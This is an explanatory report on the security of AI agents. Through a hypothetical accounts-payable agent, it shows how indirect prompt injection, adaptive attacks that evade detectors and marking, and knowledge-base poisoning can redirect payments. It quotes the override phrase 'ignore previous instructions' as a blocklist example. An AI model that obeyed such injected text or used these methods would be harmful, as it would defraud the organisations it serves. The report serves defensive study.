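# Why conventional application security controls do not fully cover AI agents

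## How an AI agent works and what application security assumes

Application security protects software from misuse through practices such as input validation, authentication, authorisation, code testing and network filtering. Most of these practices were designed for programs whose behaviour developers had written out in advance. An AI agent instead uses a language model to choose and carry out actions over several steps to complete a task. It acts through tools, which are functions it can call, for example to query a database, read a file, send an e-mail or make a web request.

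Serious proposals for securing AI agents keep the conventional security controls. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026 guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, lists strong authentication, input sanitisation and tightly limited permissions among the things an organisation needs before it uses an agent. But each of these controls can work as intended on an agent while an attack still succeeds, because they rest on an assumption about software that agents do not meet. The mismatch is clear only from the details of how an agent runs.

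### One run of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the central loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and presents the same loop as the core of every agent. Ordinary software around the model first assembles a prompt. In Codex, the prompt contains a system message, tool definitions, the developer's instructions, notes on permissions and the local environment, and then the user's request. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (integers that stand for fragments of text) and produces more tokens, which form either a final answer or a request for a tool call.

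The model doesn't execute anything. When it requests a tool call, the surrounding software runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another request, and a single task can take hundreds of calls. Ordinary code can intervene only until the software runs a call, and how much it does so varies. Bolin explains that Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox but leaves tools from outside providers to enforce their own limits.

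Very little drops out of the prompt along the way. Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the old one, so a file that the agent read at the third step is still there at the thirtieth, next to the developer's instructions, unless the software has had to condense a conversation that grew too long. This single sequence of text, which holds developer instructions, user requests and retrieved content together, is the context window. (The same term also names the maximum length of the sequence.)

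Messages in the sequence carry role labels. System messages rank above developer messages, and developer messages above the user's. But the labels are part of the model's input, and the model follows the ranking only as reliably as it has been trained to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three universities and two security groups, describes the protection from such rankings as "probabilistic at best" and therefore treats the model as an untrusted component.

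### An accounts-payable agent

As an example, a hypothetical manufacturer with a few hundred suppliers runs an agent in its accounts-payable office. The agent reads a shared mailbox to which suppliers send invoices and queries. It can search the company's knowledge base, a document store from which software retrieves passages and adds them to the model's context. It can also query the ledger and send email from the company's domain. It cannot move money. For each invoice that is due, it emails a payment instruction to the treasury desk, where an employee releases the transfer. Its memory consists of short notes on suppliers, which it saves and reads again in later sessions.

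On a normal morning, a clerk logs in and asks the agent to process the overnight invoices. The software puts the developer's instructions and the clerk's request into the context window. The model requests the unread mail, and the software fetches and appends it. The model then requests a search of the knowledge base for the company's rules on such invoices, and the software appends the passages that best match the query. A ledger query returns the purchase order. The amounts match, so the model requests an e-mail to treasury, and the software sends it. The context window now holds text from half a dozen sources, some of it written by people outside the company.

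| Text in the context window | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The development team |
| Tool descriptions | The development team, and the vendor of any tool the company bought in |
| The clerk's request | Accounts-payable staff with a login |
| Supplier e-mails and attachments | Anyone who knows the address |
| Knowledge-base passages | Employees with editing rights, and outsiders whose documents those employees upload |
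| Ledger entries | Finance staff, and suppliers wherever a description field copies the wording of an invoice |
| Memory | The agent, drawing on anything it has read |

The accounts-payable mailbox has to accept email from strangers because new suppliers need to reach it. The less obvious inputs are probably more worrying. A supplier's onboarding pack that somebody uploaded two years ago can look like company policy when the agent retrieves it from the knowledge base, and a line from an invoice can look like a financial record when it comes from the ledger. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that inserting data from tools and memory into the context window greatly enlarges what an attacker can reach. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and telling treasury whom to pay is not clearly one of those.

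### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which text placed in a model's context makes it act against the instructions of its developer or user. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which a developer's prompt told GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained a competing instruction. GPT-3 followed the instruction in the passage, even after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and attributed the weakness to developers joining their own instructions and untrusted text into one string. Within days, people used the attack to make a recruitment company's Twitter bot post nonsense and threats.

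According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble noticed the problem before Willison and reported it to OpenAI in May 2022 under the name "command injection". Wikipedia also records that Willison distinguished prompt injection from jailbreaking, which gets a model past its own safety training. Prompt injection exploits the model's failure to tell the developer's instructions from other people's text, and its output may be innocuous in itself, such as a translation or a payment instruction.

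Willison first hoped for an interface that would accept instructions and data as separate parameters. Four days after naming prompt injection, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat the familiar web exploits but had no idea how to beat this one reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to his original post saying that separate parameters looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the language models of the time. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, David C still found that large language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

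In these early cases the attacker typed straight into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with no direct access to an agent can inject prompts through content it reads while working, such as a web page, e-mail or document. This is called indirect prompt injection. The paper demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, where text on a web page could steer the model even when the human visitor could not see the text. One delivery route it described was e-mail to an assistant that reads its owner's messages and can send replies. Indirect injection is the version that matters for the accounts-payable agent, because its attackers do not have logins.

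### What the conventional controls check

Security designers start from trust boundaries, the lines where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and must be checked. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the example of the line between the public internet and a private network. It describes the usual treatment as authenticating and authorising the calls that cross, and validating the data or blocking it.

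Suppose the invented company had no agent and ran an ordinary web portal instead, in which suppliers fill in a form for each invoice.

- **Input validation** checks that each value has the form the program expects. The amount must be a number, the date must exist, and the bank account number must have the right length and pass its checksum.
- **Authentication** checks who is making the request, by password, security key or certificate. After it, the portal can tie everything in the session to one supplier's account.
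- **Authorisation** checks whether that account may do what it is asking to do. A supplier may view its own invoices and no one else's, and may not mark any of them as paid.
- **Network filtering** checks which machines may connect to which, and over what protocol. The portal's server can reach the ledger database and the mail server, and the firewall drops anything else.

Designers rely on two further ideas when deciding how much to allow. Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its current task needs. A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every requested action against a policy before it is carried out. The idea is much older than language models, and the standard example is an operating system that checks each attempt to open a file. The glossary entry for the *general reference monitor concept* from NIST, the US standards institute, covers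 "any mechanism that enforces a constraint". A reference monitor must catch every request, resist tampering and stay small enough for people to verify.

All of this assumes that developer-written code determines which operations an input can trigger. A supplier can type anything into the portal's remarks field, including a demand for immediate payment to a different account, and the code will only store and display it. Attackers sometimes break this assumption, as with SQL injection, but developers can restore it by fixing the code.

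Each check can be narrow because it assumes that the application runs a fixed program. Validation can check only the form of a value because the code already determines what a well-formed value will do. A login is informative because the request expresses what the logged-in person wants. Administrators can write permissions in advance because they know which operations the application will perform, and a list of permitted connections roughly defines permitted behaviour because every connection has a known purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of Android, where a developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and can therefore declare its permissions at installation. An agent has no such fixed program. Its user describes a task in ordinary language, and the task can change as the agent works.

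An agent's developer sets some limits on what it can do. The accounts-payable agent, for example, can use only a short list of tools. But the model chooses the tool, the order and the arguments after reading everything in the context window, including e-mails from strangers. The user's request does not reliably narrow that choice. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave an e-mail assistant a request that authorised only reading, along with messages that invited a reply. The assistant, which ran on the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B, should never have replied, but it did so in 49.8% of cases, and in 54.0% when the message falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to act. This was one model, and not a recent one, so the percentages will not carry over to other agents. Still, the small gap between the two conditions suggests that the unauthorised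 replies depended little on deception.

### One hostile e-mail

Suppose an outsider emails the accounts-payable mailbox, posing as a supplier the company has paid for years. The message comes from a properly registered domain that differs from the supplier's by one letter. It contains a polite covering note and an invoice for a plausible amount. In the note, the outsider mentions a new bank account and claims that the finance department has already approved the change.

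The mail gateway finds no malware or malformed attachments because there are none, and the account number passes its checksum. A filter trained to spot prompt injection may not help much either, since the note is ordinary business prose. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two such filters from Meta on 4,200 pairs of professional e-mails. The e-mails in each pair differed only in whether one clause falsely claimed authority. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The e-mail alone cannot show whether the change is genuine, because suppliers do change banks and finance departments do approve such changes.

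The clerk logs in with a password and a security key and asks the agent to process the overnight invoices. The agent presents its own valid credentials to the ledger and the mail server. The model generates a request to read the supplier's open purchase orders, then one to e-mail the new account number to treasury. The agent has permission to do both, and it sends dozens of similar e-mails every day. Each connection is on the firewall's list, and no company machine contacts the attacker's. Treasury receives an instruction from the usual sender in the usual format, and someone releases the money. If the outsider had wanted information instead, the agent would have sent a reply with a statement of open balances by the same permitted route.

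The model might have refused, since a changed account number is a well-known sign of fraud and a capable model will often flag it. But this company's only safeguards are the model's judgement and, after it, the alertness of whoever is at the treasury desk. Security specialists have been describing similar attacks for some time. In August 2024 Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, showed at the Black Hat conference that he could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant change the recipient of a bank transfer by sending an e-mail. Futurism reported that the targeted employee did not have to open it. Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* describes the same kind of substitution of account numbers, and Fortune (2024) noted that all of Bargury's attacks used the product as its makers intended. *A2AS* (2025), an industry proposal for agent defences,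 includes a scenario in which hidden text in an invoice replaces the supplier's account number with the attacker's.

Bargury sells protection against such attacks, and Copilot has had two years of changes since. *Render Before Reading* (2026) provides more recent evidence. On one test task, a plain invoice with the attacker's request added worked against all four models that human testers had targeted. It also worked on individual tasks against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which often resisted more elaborate attempts. Results on single tasks don't show how often the attack would succeed in an office, but they do show that crude models are not the only ones vulnerable to it.

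Stronger checks on the payment would not necessarily have caught the fraud. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of Google's protocol for payments by agents, points out that cryptographic mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that produced the mandate, so a transaction can be valid and still not be what the user wanted. The logs would not have revealed the fraud either. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an attacker uses a procurement agent's excessive permissions to alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit trail looks legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action. The invented company may well learn of the fraud only when the real supplier calls some weeks later about an unpaid invoice.

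## Input validation when instructions and data share one text

The mail gateway in the accounts-payable example let the fraudulent invoice through because nothing in it was malformed. Web applications used to have a related weakness, in which text typed into a form could become a command to the database, and developers found a complete fix. Much of the argument about securing agents is about why nobody has managed to do the same for a language model.

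### How a parameterised query stops SQL injection

Suppose the company's web portal has a box where suppliers type an invoice number to look up its status. If the developer was careless, the portal's code pastes whatever is typed between two quotation marks in a command written in SQL, the database's query language, and sends the result as one string. The database uses punctuation to determine the string's structure. If an attacker types a quotation mark followed by some SQL, the database treats the mark as the end of the invoice number and runs the rest as part of the command.

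With a parameterised query, the exchange goes like this:

1. The portal sends the database a command with a placeholder where the invoice number will go.
2. The database parses the command and fixes its structure, including which table to read and which column to compare.
3. The portal sends the contents of the box separately, as the value for the placeholder.
4. The database carries out the fixed command, comparing the value character by character with the invoice numbers it holds.

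With a parameterised query, the database finishes parsing the command before the attacker's text arrives, so a quotation mark in that text is treated as an ordinary character and matches no invoice. Because this protection doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing it or trying again. However, it only prevents data from being run as a command, so a well-formed but false invoice number is still accepted.

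### Why a prompt has no placeholder

Developers who use a language model usually get separate fields for their own instructions and the user's text, but the contents of both end up in the same context window with only role labels between them. Unlike a parameterized query, this arrangement has no stage that finishes parsing the instructions before the untrusted text arrives. The model computes each next token from the whole sequence, including untrusted text such as a supplier's invoice.

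David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models do not separate instructions from data. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, so a parameterised query enforces a distinction that the engine already makes. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". He concludes that prompt injection may well never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and he thinks comparing the two is dangerous because it leads people with long experience of web security to expect one. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and considering not using a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. By his account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made them rare. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build generative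 AI into most of their applications.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the context window with processor memory. In a buffer overflow, a program copies input into a space too small for it, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. The attacker then gets the processor to run the spilled bytes as code. To prevent this, operating systems mark regions of memory as writable or executable but not both, and the processor will not run anything from a writable region, whatever it contains. A context window has no equivalent marking that the model must obey. The paper leaves open whether anyone can precisely define the separation between instructions and data for language models, and whether a model that provably maintains it would be practical to build.

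The memory comparison also shows that separating instructions from data does not stop every attack. Attackers learned to get round the marking with return-oriented programming, in which they supply only data but choose it so that the program jumps between fragments of its own legitimate code. The paper predicts a similar gap in agents, where hostile data could still end up in a tool's arguments even if the agent followed no outside instruction. For example, an agent that treated every word of the fraudulent invoice as data could still copy the new account number into a payment instruction.

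### What format and length checks still do

Conventional validation is still useful wherever a value has a fixed form. When the accounts-payable model requests a tool call, ordinary code can check before running it that the amount is a number and that the purchase-order number has the right number of digits. These checks work regardless of what the model has read, because they run outside it. They also prevent anyone from passing written instructions through these fields, since a field that accepts only a number can't hold a sentence.

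Some real attacks would fail at this point. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched the web for injected instructions and found 157 meant to make an agent pass on a destructive command, such as one to delete database tables. A ledger tool that accepts only a purchase-order number cannot pass on such a command. Other injections they found are meant to make the agent produce text until it runs out of room, and a cap on output length would stop those.

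Cleaning the input can also help if developers do it carefully. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a web page that browsers never display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Software can remove these by passing on only what a human visitor would see. Flattening the whole page into plain text, however, may make models more likely to follow injected instructions. In the team's tests on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the model received the page with its structure intact. Presumably, models can more easily disregard a comment when it is still marked as one.

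These checks do not stop an attack written in ordinary prose. The outsider's claim that finance has approved the new account is short and grammatical, and only a very tight length limit would exclude it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends rejecting input that fails explicit criteria instead of trying to repair it, but acknowledges that input that passes may still carry an attacker's instructions.

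### Blocklists, detectors, marking and training

Developers cannot design a system that makes injected instructions impossible, so they try to recognise them or make the model less likely to follow them. The crudest method is a blocklist, which searches text for listed phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and reports whether it finds any. This takes so little computation that Khodayari and colleagues could search more than a billion pages for 3,963 phrases.

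Blocklists of injection phrases miss reworded attacks and also block harmless text. David C warns that an attacker has infinitely many ways to rephrase a blocked sentence. Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 matches for such phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but manual checking confirmed only 12,075 as injections. The other 57% came from sources such as tutorials, source-code examples and news articles about prompt injection.

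The more sophisticated defences usually come with impressive test results. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of these results are misleading, because researchers had tested their defences against fixed sets of old attacks or weak automated ones. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, using a method suited to each. Most of the attacks were automated loops in which a program proposed a text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to propose better texts. In one version, a language model learned to write attacks by reinforcement learning. In another, a language model mutated the best texts so far. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition.

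Two of the 12 defences mainly concern jailbreaks. The results for the other ten were as follows.

| Defence | Type | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Injection detector | Above 90% success against each |
| PIGuard | Injection detector | 71% success |
| MELON | Detector that compares two runs | 76% success, 95% when the attacker knew the method |
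| Data Sentinel | Detector with a hidden key | Bypassed in every case |
| Spotlighting | Marking | Above 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeating the user's request | Above 95% success |
| StruQ | Training | Success in every case |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% success |

An **injection detector** is a separate, usually small model trained on examples of harmless and hostile text. It scores each passage, and the surrounding software withholds the passage if the score exceeds a threshold. The attacks that got past the detectors often resembled office notes about company policy, with a harmful step presented as routine procedure. Whether such a note is hostile depends on the company's actual policy, which a detector cannot determine from the note alone. Lowering the threshold would also flag many honest notes. Meta's filters probably failed on Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's e-mails for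 the same reason.

MELON and Data Sentinel try to detect injected instructions by checking how a passage affects a model's behaviour. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key to repeat, followed by the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has evidently followed instructions in the text instead, and the software flags the text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. A tool call that appears in both runs must have come from the content and not from the user. Nasr and colleagues beat MELON with attacks that had no effect when the model was only summarising. They beat Data Sentinel with text that redefined the task instead of openly replacing it.

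**Marking** leaves the model unchanged and adds delimiters around parts of the assembled prompt, along with a note on how to treat each part. Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, works this way. Prompt Sandwiching, a related method, repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to keep the model on task. Neither method accepts or rejects text, so both depend on the model to follow these cues. It often does. The stock attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two methods. The adaptive attacks worked by presenting the attacker's task as something the agent had to complete before it could serve the user. Reminding the model of the user's request then doesn't help, because the model already treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

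Developers can train a model on many examples of injected instructions, each paired with the behaviour they want, with the aim that it ranks instructions by source and gives no weight to those in retrieved content. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's stock attacks. Most of the successful attacks against StruQ and MetaSecAlign imitated the system's own messages, so training had evidently made the models follow instructions based on their style as much as their position. Nasr and colleagues point out that training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks similarly did not carry over to new ones. Generating new attacks against the current model during training did help with image classifiers, and some developers of language models have moved in that direction. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Anthropic exposes Claude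 to injections in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards it for identifying and refusing them.

The rates in the table show what a very well-placed attacker can do. The search program received the detector's confidence score after each try, which a stranger writing to a company mailbox would not. The team set no serious limit on computing power because it wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that took. It used different benchmarks for different defences, so these figures can't be used to rank them. The target models named in the paper, such as Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer recent. However, human attackers did better than the search program on a subset of scenarios where the team compared the two. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues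 still recommend detectors as one layer among several, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### One attempt and many

Public competitions measure something different, the share of individual attempts that succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran it, with sponsorship from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. NIST's centre for AI standards, which calls these attacks "agent hijacking", helped to publish the results. Participants wrote text for a fixed spot in an e-mail, file or web page. To succeed, the text had to make the agent take a specified harmful action within its normal line of work, such as marking an e-mail about a contract deadline as read. In nearly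 all of the 41 scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign that anything had happened.

Participants succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust overall. Participants could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and 12.8% of submitted attempts succeeded. Unlike real attackers, they could see the conversation so far and knew which tool call to target. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on what a single message can do, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. They ran most of the models with extended reasoning switched off.

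Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Reducing *p* to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but making 1,000 attempts raises it back to about 63%. An email address that has to accept mail from strangers can easily receive that many messages in a year.

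Developers now publish rates for repeated attempts, so readers can check this calculation. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the test report that accompanies the model, gives results on a benchmark with attacks drawn from a red-teaming competition. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and are not comparable with the rest. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

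| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

Every measured rate is lower than it would be if attempts were independent, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks always succeed in one of 100 scenarios and never in the other 99. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, and after 100 attempts at each scenario the attacker has still broken only 1% of them, whereas independent attempts would have broken about 63%. Anthropic's tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool, came close to this extreme. In 14 scenarios where Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen,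 with 200 attempts at each, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. If every scenario had had that success rate, about nine would have been broken, but all of the roughly 15 successes were in one scenario. The average rate therefore overstates the risk for most tasks and greatly understates it for a few, and a company doesn't know in advance which kind of task it has built an agent for.

The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chances, because it assumes that attempts are independent and that the hundredth is no more likely to succeed than the first. People learn from failures, and so do the programs that Nasr and colleagues used. Their success rate against marking rose from about 1% with stock attacks to above 95% with a program that learned from its scores. In the 2026 competition, though, successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate for every model, so learning across the whole crowd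 did not make later attempts noticeably more successful.

An attack that works on one company's agent can also be reused against every other company that runs a similar one. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the example of one e-mail sent to a thousand inboxes. If the attack had an independent 1% chance of succeeding at each inbox, there would be about ten victims. When the same model is behind every inbox, the attack is more likely to succeed at hardly any of them or nearly all.

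David C advises logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and their failed attempts leave traces. This helps only if someone checks the logs before an attempt succeeds.

### How far models have improved

Some people who work on these models think the problem is shrinking fast. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026) and found this more exciting than its other test scores. Test results support his claim. On the benchmark in the table, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. With extended thinking on, the share of successful attempts in Shade's coding scenarios fell from 7.03% to 0.56%. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 does better on the external benchmark than any of the company's earlier models.

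Anthropic tested its models against prompt injection in 129 browser environments, with ten attempts in each. Attacks succeeded in 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 on its own, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8. No attempt against Opus 5 succeeded once Anthropic switched on auto mode, in which a set of detectors inspects incoming tool results and a separate classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted this result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

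Calling the problem solved would be an overstatement. Even if the 129 test environments were a fair sample of the web, zero successful attacks among them would be consistent with attacks succeeding in about 2% of environments. Anthropic tested its own product, and its account doesn't indicate that the attackers tuned their attacks to auto mode itself, as attackers did with the defences that failed in *The Attacker Moves Second*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attacks developed separately for a model and its guard defeated the two when used together. Still, this is a much better position than the one Nasr and colleagues described less than a year earlier, and auto mode also cut the attack success rate for the far weaker Opus 4.8 to 0.08%. Auto mode goes beyond input validation because its outgoing classifier judges actions rather than text.

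The improvement is also uneven. Mythos 5 was nearly as robust as Opus 5 on the external benchmark, but without safeguards, 29.7% of browser attempts against it succeeded, compared with under 1% for the smaller Sonnet 5. Other developers' models vary as much. On the external benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9% for Luna, the least robust version of GPT-5.6. VentureBeat's coverage of the Opus 4.8 card noted that other developers do not break their results down by type of task. A company whose agent runs on a different model, or in a mailbox instead of a browser, therefore cannot assume that Anthropic's best results apply to it.

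Robustness training may also not prevent some errors. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the meaning of natural-language instructions depends on context, so a model's interpretation of them is a poor basis for authorisation, however well the model resists manipulation. For example, a model that resisted every injected command could still accept a false notice that a supplier had changed banks.

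### Injections on the public web

Success rates don't measure how many injection attempts an agent will encounter. Khodayari and colleagues made one of the first large measurements of how common injections are on the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, then grouped similar matches and checked them by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or roughly eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000.

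The site's own operator had placed about 81% of these instructions, often in a header sent with the page. Another 18% came from people who supplied content to a platform, such as job postings, and only 2% from comments and similar user posts. After adding results from two services that scan internet-connected machines, the team classified 15,387 injections by purpose, some under more than one heading. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it return rubbish. There were 4,093 meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text from automated reuse, and 3,096 meant to expose visitors that are bots. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate, and only 13 were meant to extract confidential data.

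About 99% of the injections bluntly tell the model to do a different task, and 54 templates account for 95% of the collection. Current models should resist most of these, and even a blocklist would catch them. But the search that found them was in effect a blocklist, so it would have missed any injection that avoids the usual phrases, including the invoice fraud. The crawl also covered only public pages, so it doesn't measure injections in private mailboxes, where an attacker can choose a target worth some effort. The measurement is best read as a lower bound on crude injections on the open web, and as evidence that outright theft was rarely their purpose in late 2025.

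### Instructions that an agent ought to follow

The notices against automated reuse complicate any plan to make models ignore instructions in data. An agent's developer might well want it to respect a request not to copy personal details, even if the request comes from a stranger's web page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a more everyday example, in which an agent has to read and follow the documentation for an unfamiliar API (a programming interface to someone else's software). People value agents partly because agents can work out the details of a vague task from what they find, and much of what they find is instructions.

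The accounts-payable agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds in data to do its job. It searches the knowledge base to learn the company's rules on invoices, and it should obey them. A supplier's request to include a purchase-order number in the subject line of any reply is harmless, but a request to send replies to a new address might not be. A model trained to follow only the instructions in the developer's and the clerk's messages would be safer but of little use.

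A workable rule would thus have to identify the instructions within the data and then specify which of them to follow. Conventional computing has policies for the second step, such as control-flow integrity, which restricts which code a running program may jump to. The paper finds no equivalent for agents. A web browser tracks which address each script came from, but an agent often has no dependable record of who wrote a sentence in its context window. Designs such as CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, move the decision out of the model by running its plan through an interpreter that enforces a policy.

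## Poisoned knowledge bases, memories and tool descriptions

In the accounts-payable example, the agent received the fraudulent invoice on the morning it arrived. An attacker can also plant text in the knowledge base, the agent's memory or a tool description for the agent to read weeks later. By then the text sits among the company's rules and the agent's own notes, so it no longer looks like something a stranger sent. Any filter that inspected it on arrival will have run long before the agent reads it.

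### How a passage reaches the context window

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to connect a knowledge base to a language model. It works as follows:

1. Software splits each document into passages, or chunks, of perhaps a few hundred words.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions.
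3. When the agent searches, the software turns its query into a vector in the same way.
4. The software scores each passage by comparing its vector *p* with the query's vector *q*, usually by cosine similarity.
5. The *k* passages with the highest scores enter the context window, where *k* is a small number such as 5.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ × ‖*p*‖)

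The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It depends only on the text of the query and the passage, not on who wrote the passage, when they wrote it, or whether it is true.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the accounts-payable agent searches for the rule on suppliers' new bank accounts. The query's vector is (2, 2, 1), which has length 3, and *k* is 2.

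| Passage | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| How to record new bank details in the ledger | (2, 1, 2) | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| Phone the supplier before accepting a change of payee | (0, 3, 4) | 10 / (3 × 5) = 0.67 |
| How to claim travel expenses | (0, 0, 1) | 1 / (3 × 1) = 0.33 |
| Planted passage about new bank accounts | (6, 3, 2) | 20 / (3 × 7) = 0.95 |

Normally, the agent receives the ledger instructions and the rule about phoning. Suppose a supplier's onboarding pack contains a planted passage claiming that finance has already verified any bank change sent by e-mail. The agent now receives that passage and the ledger instructions, while the phone rule drops to third place and out of the context window. The agent then follows the only rule it can see, even though the real rule is still in the knowledge base, unaltered, where anyone who checks will find it.

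### What a poisoned passage has to do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for an attack of this kind. The software must retrieve the poisoned passage for the attacker's target question, and the passage must then change the model's answer. With an agent, the passage can change actions as well as answers.

The researchers tested this attack on a knowledge base of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. They planted five short texts for each of 100 factual questions. Each text combined wording close to the question with a false account that led to the wrong answer. They assumed the attacker could neither read the knowledge base nor query the retrieval software. PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The rate was 99% with a knowledge base of 5.2 million passages and 91% with one of 8.8 million.

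The comparisons show that an attack needs both conditions. Texts that only repeated the question were retrieved in every search but produced the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. Texts that contained only the false account produced it 69% of the time, and the rate was not higher largely because the software retrieved only about half of them.

The result is less surprising than the millions of genuine passages make it look, because a planted text competes only with passages about the same question, and any knowledge base has few of those. The number of planted texts matters more than the size of the knowledge base. The team planted five texts per question and the software retrieved five passages. About 96% of the planted texts were retrieved, so the model usually saw only the attacker's version. *PoisonedRAG* is best read as measuring what happens when an attacker controls everything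 a model reads on a subject. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) removed this advantage by allowing only one planted text per question, and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

### False facts, hidden instructions and poisoned training data

A planted passage can contain an instruction, such as to give a certain answer, or simply false information. Zou and colleagues tried both, and in the Wikipedia test, instructions succeeded 62% of the time and false information 97%. Instructions are also easier for a detector to spot.

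The difference matters for defence. False facts, such as the account number in the fraudulent invoice, would still mislead a model that treated all retrieved text as data rather than instructions, because the agent relies on the knowledge base for its facts.

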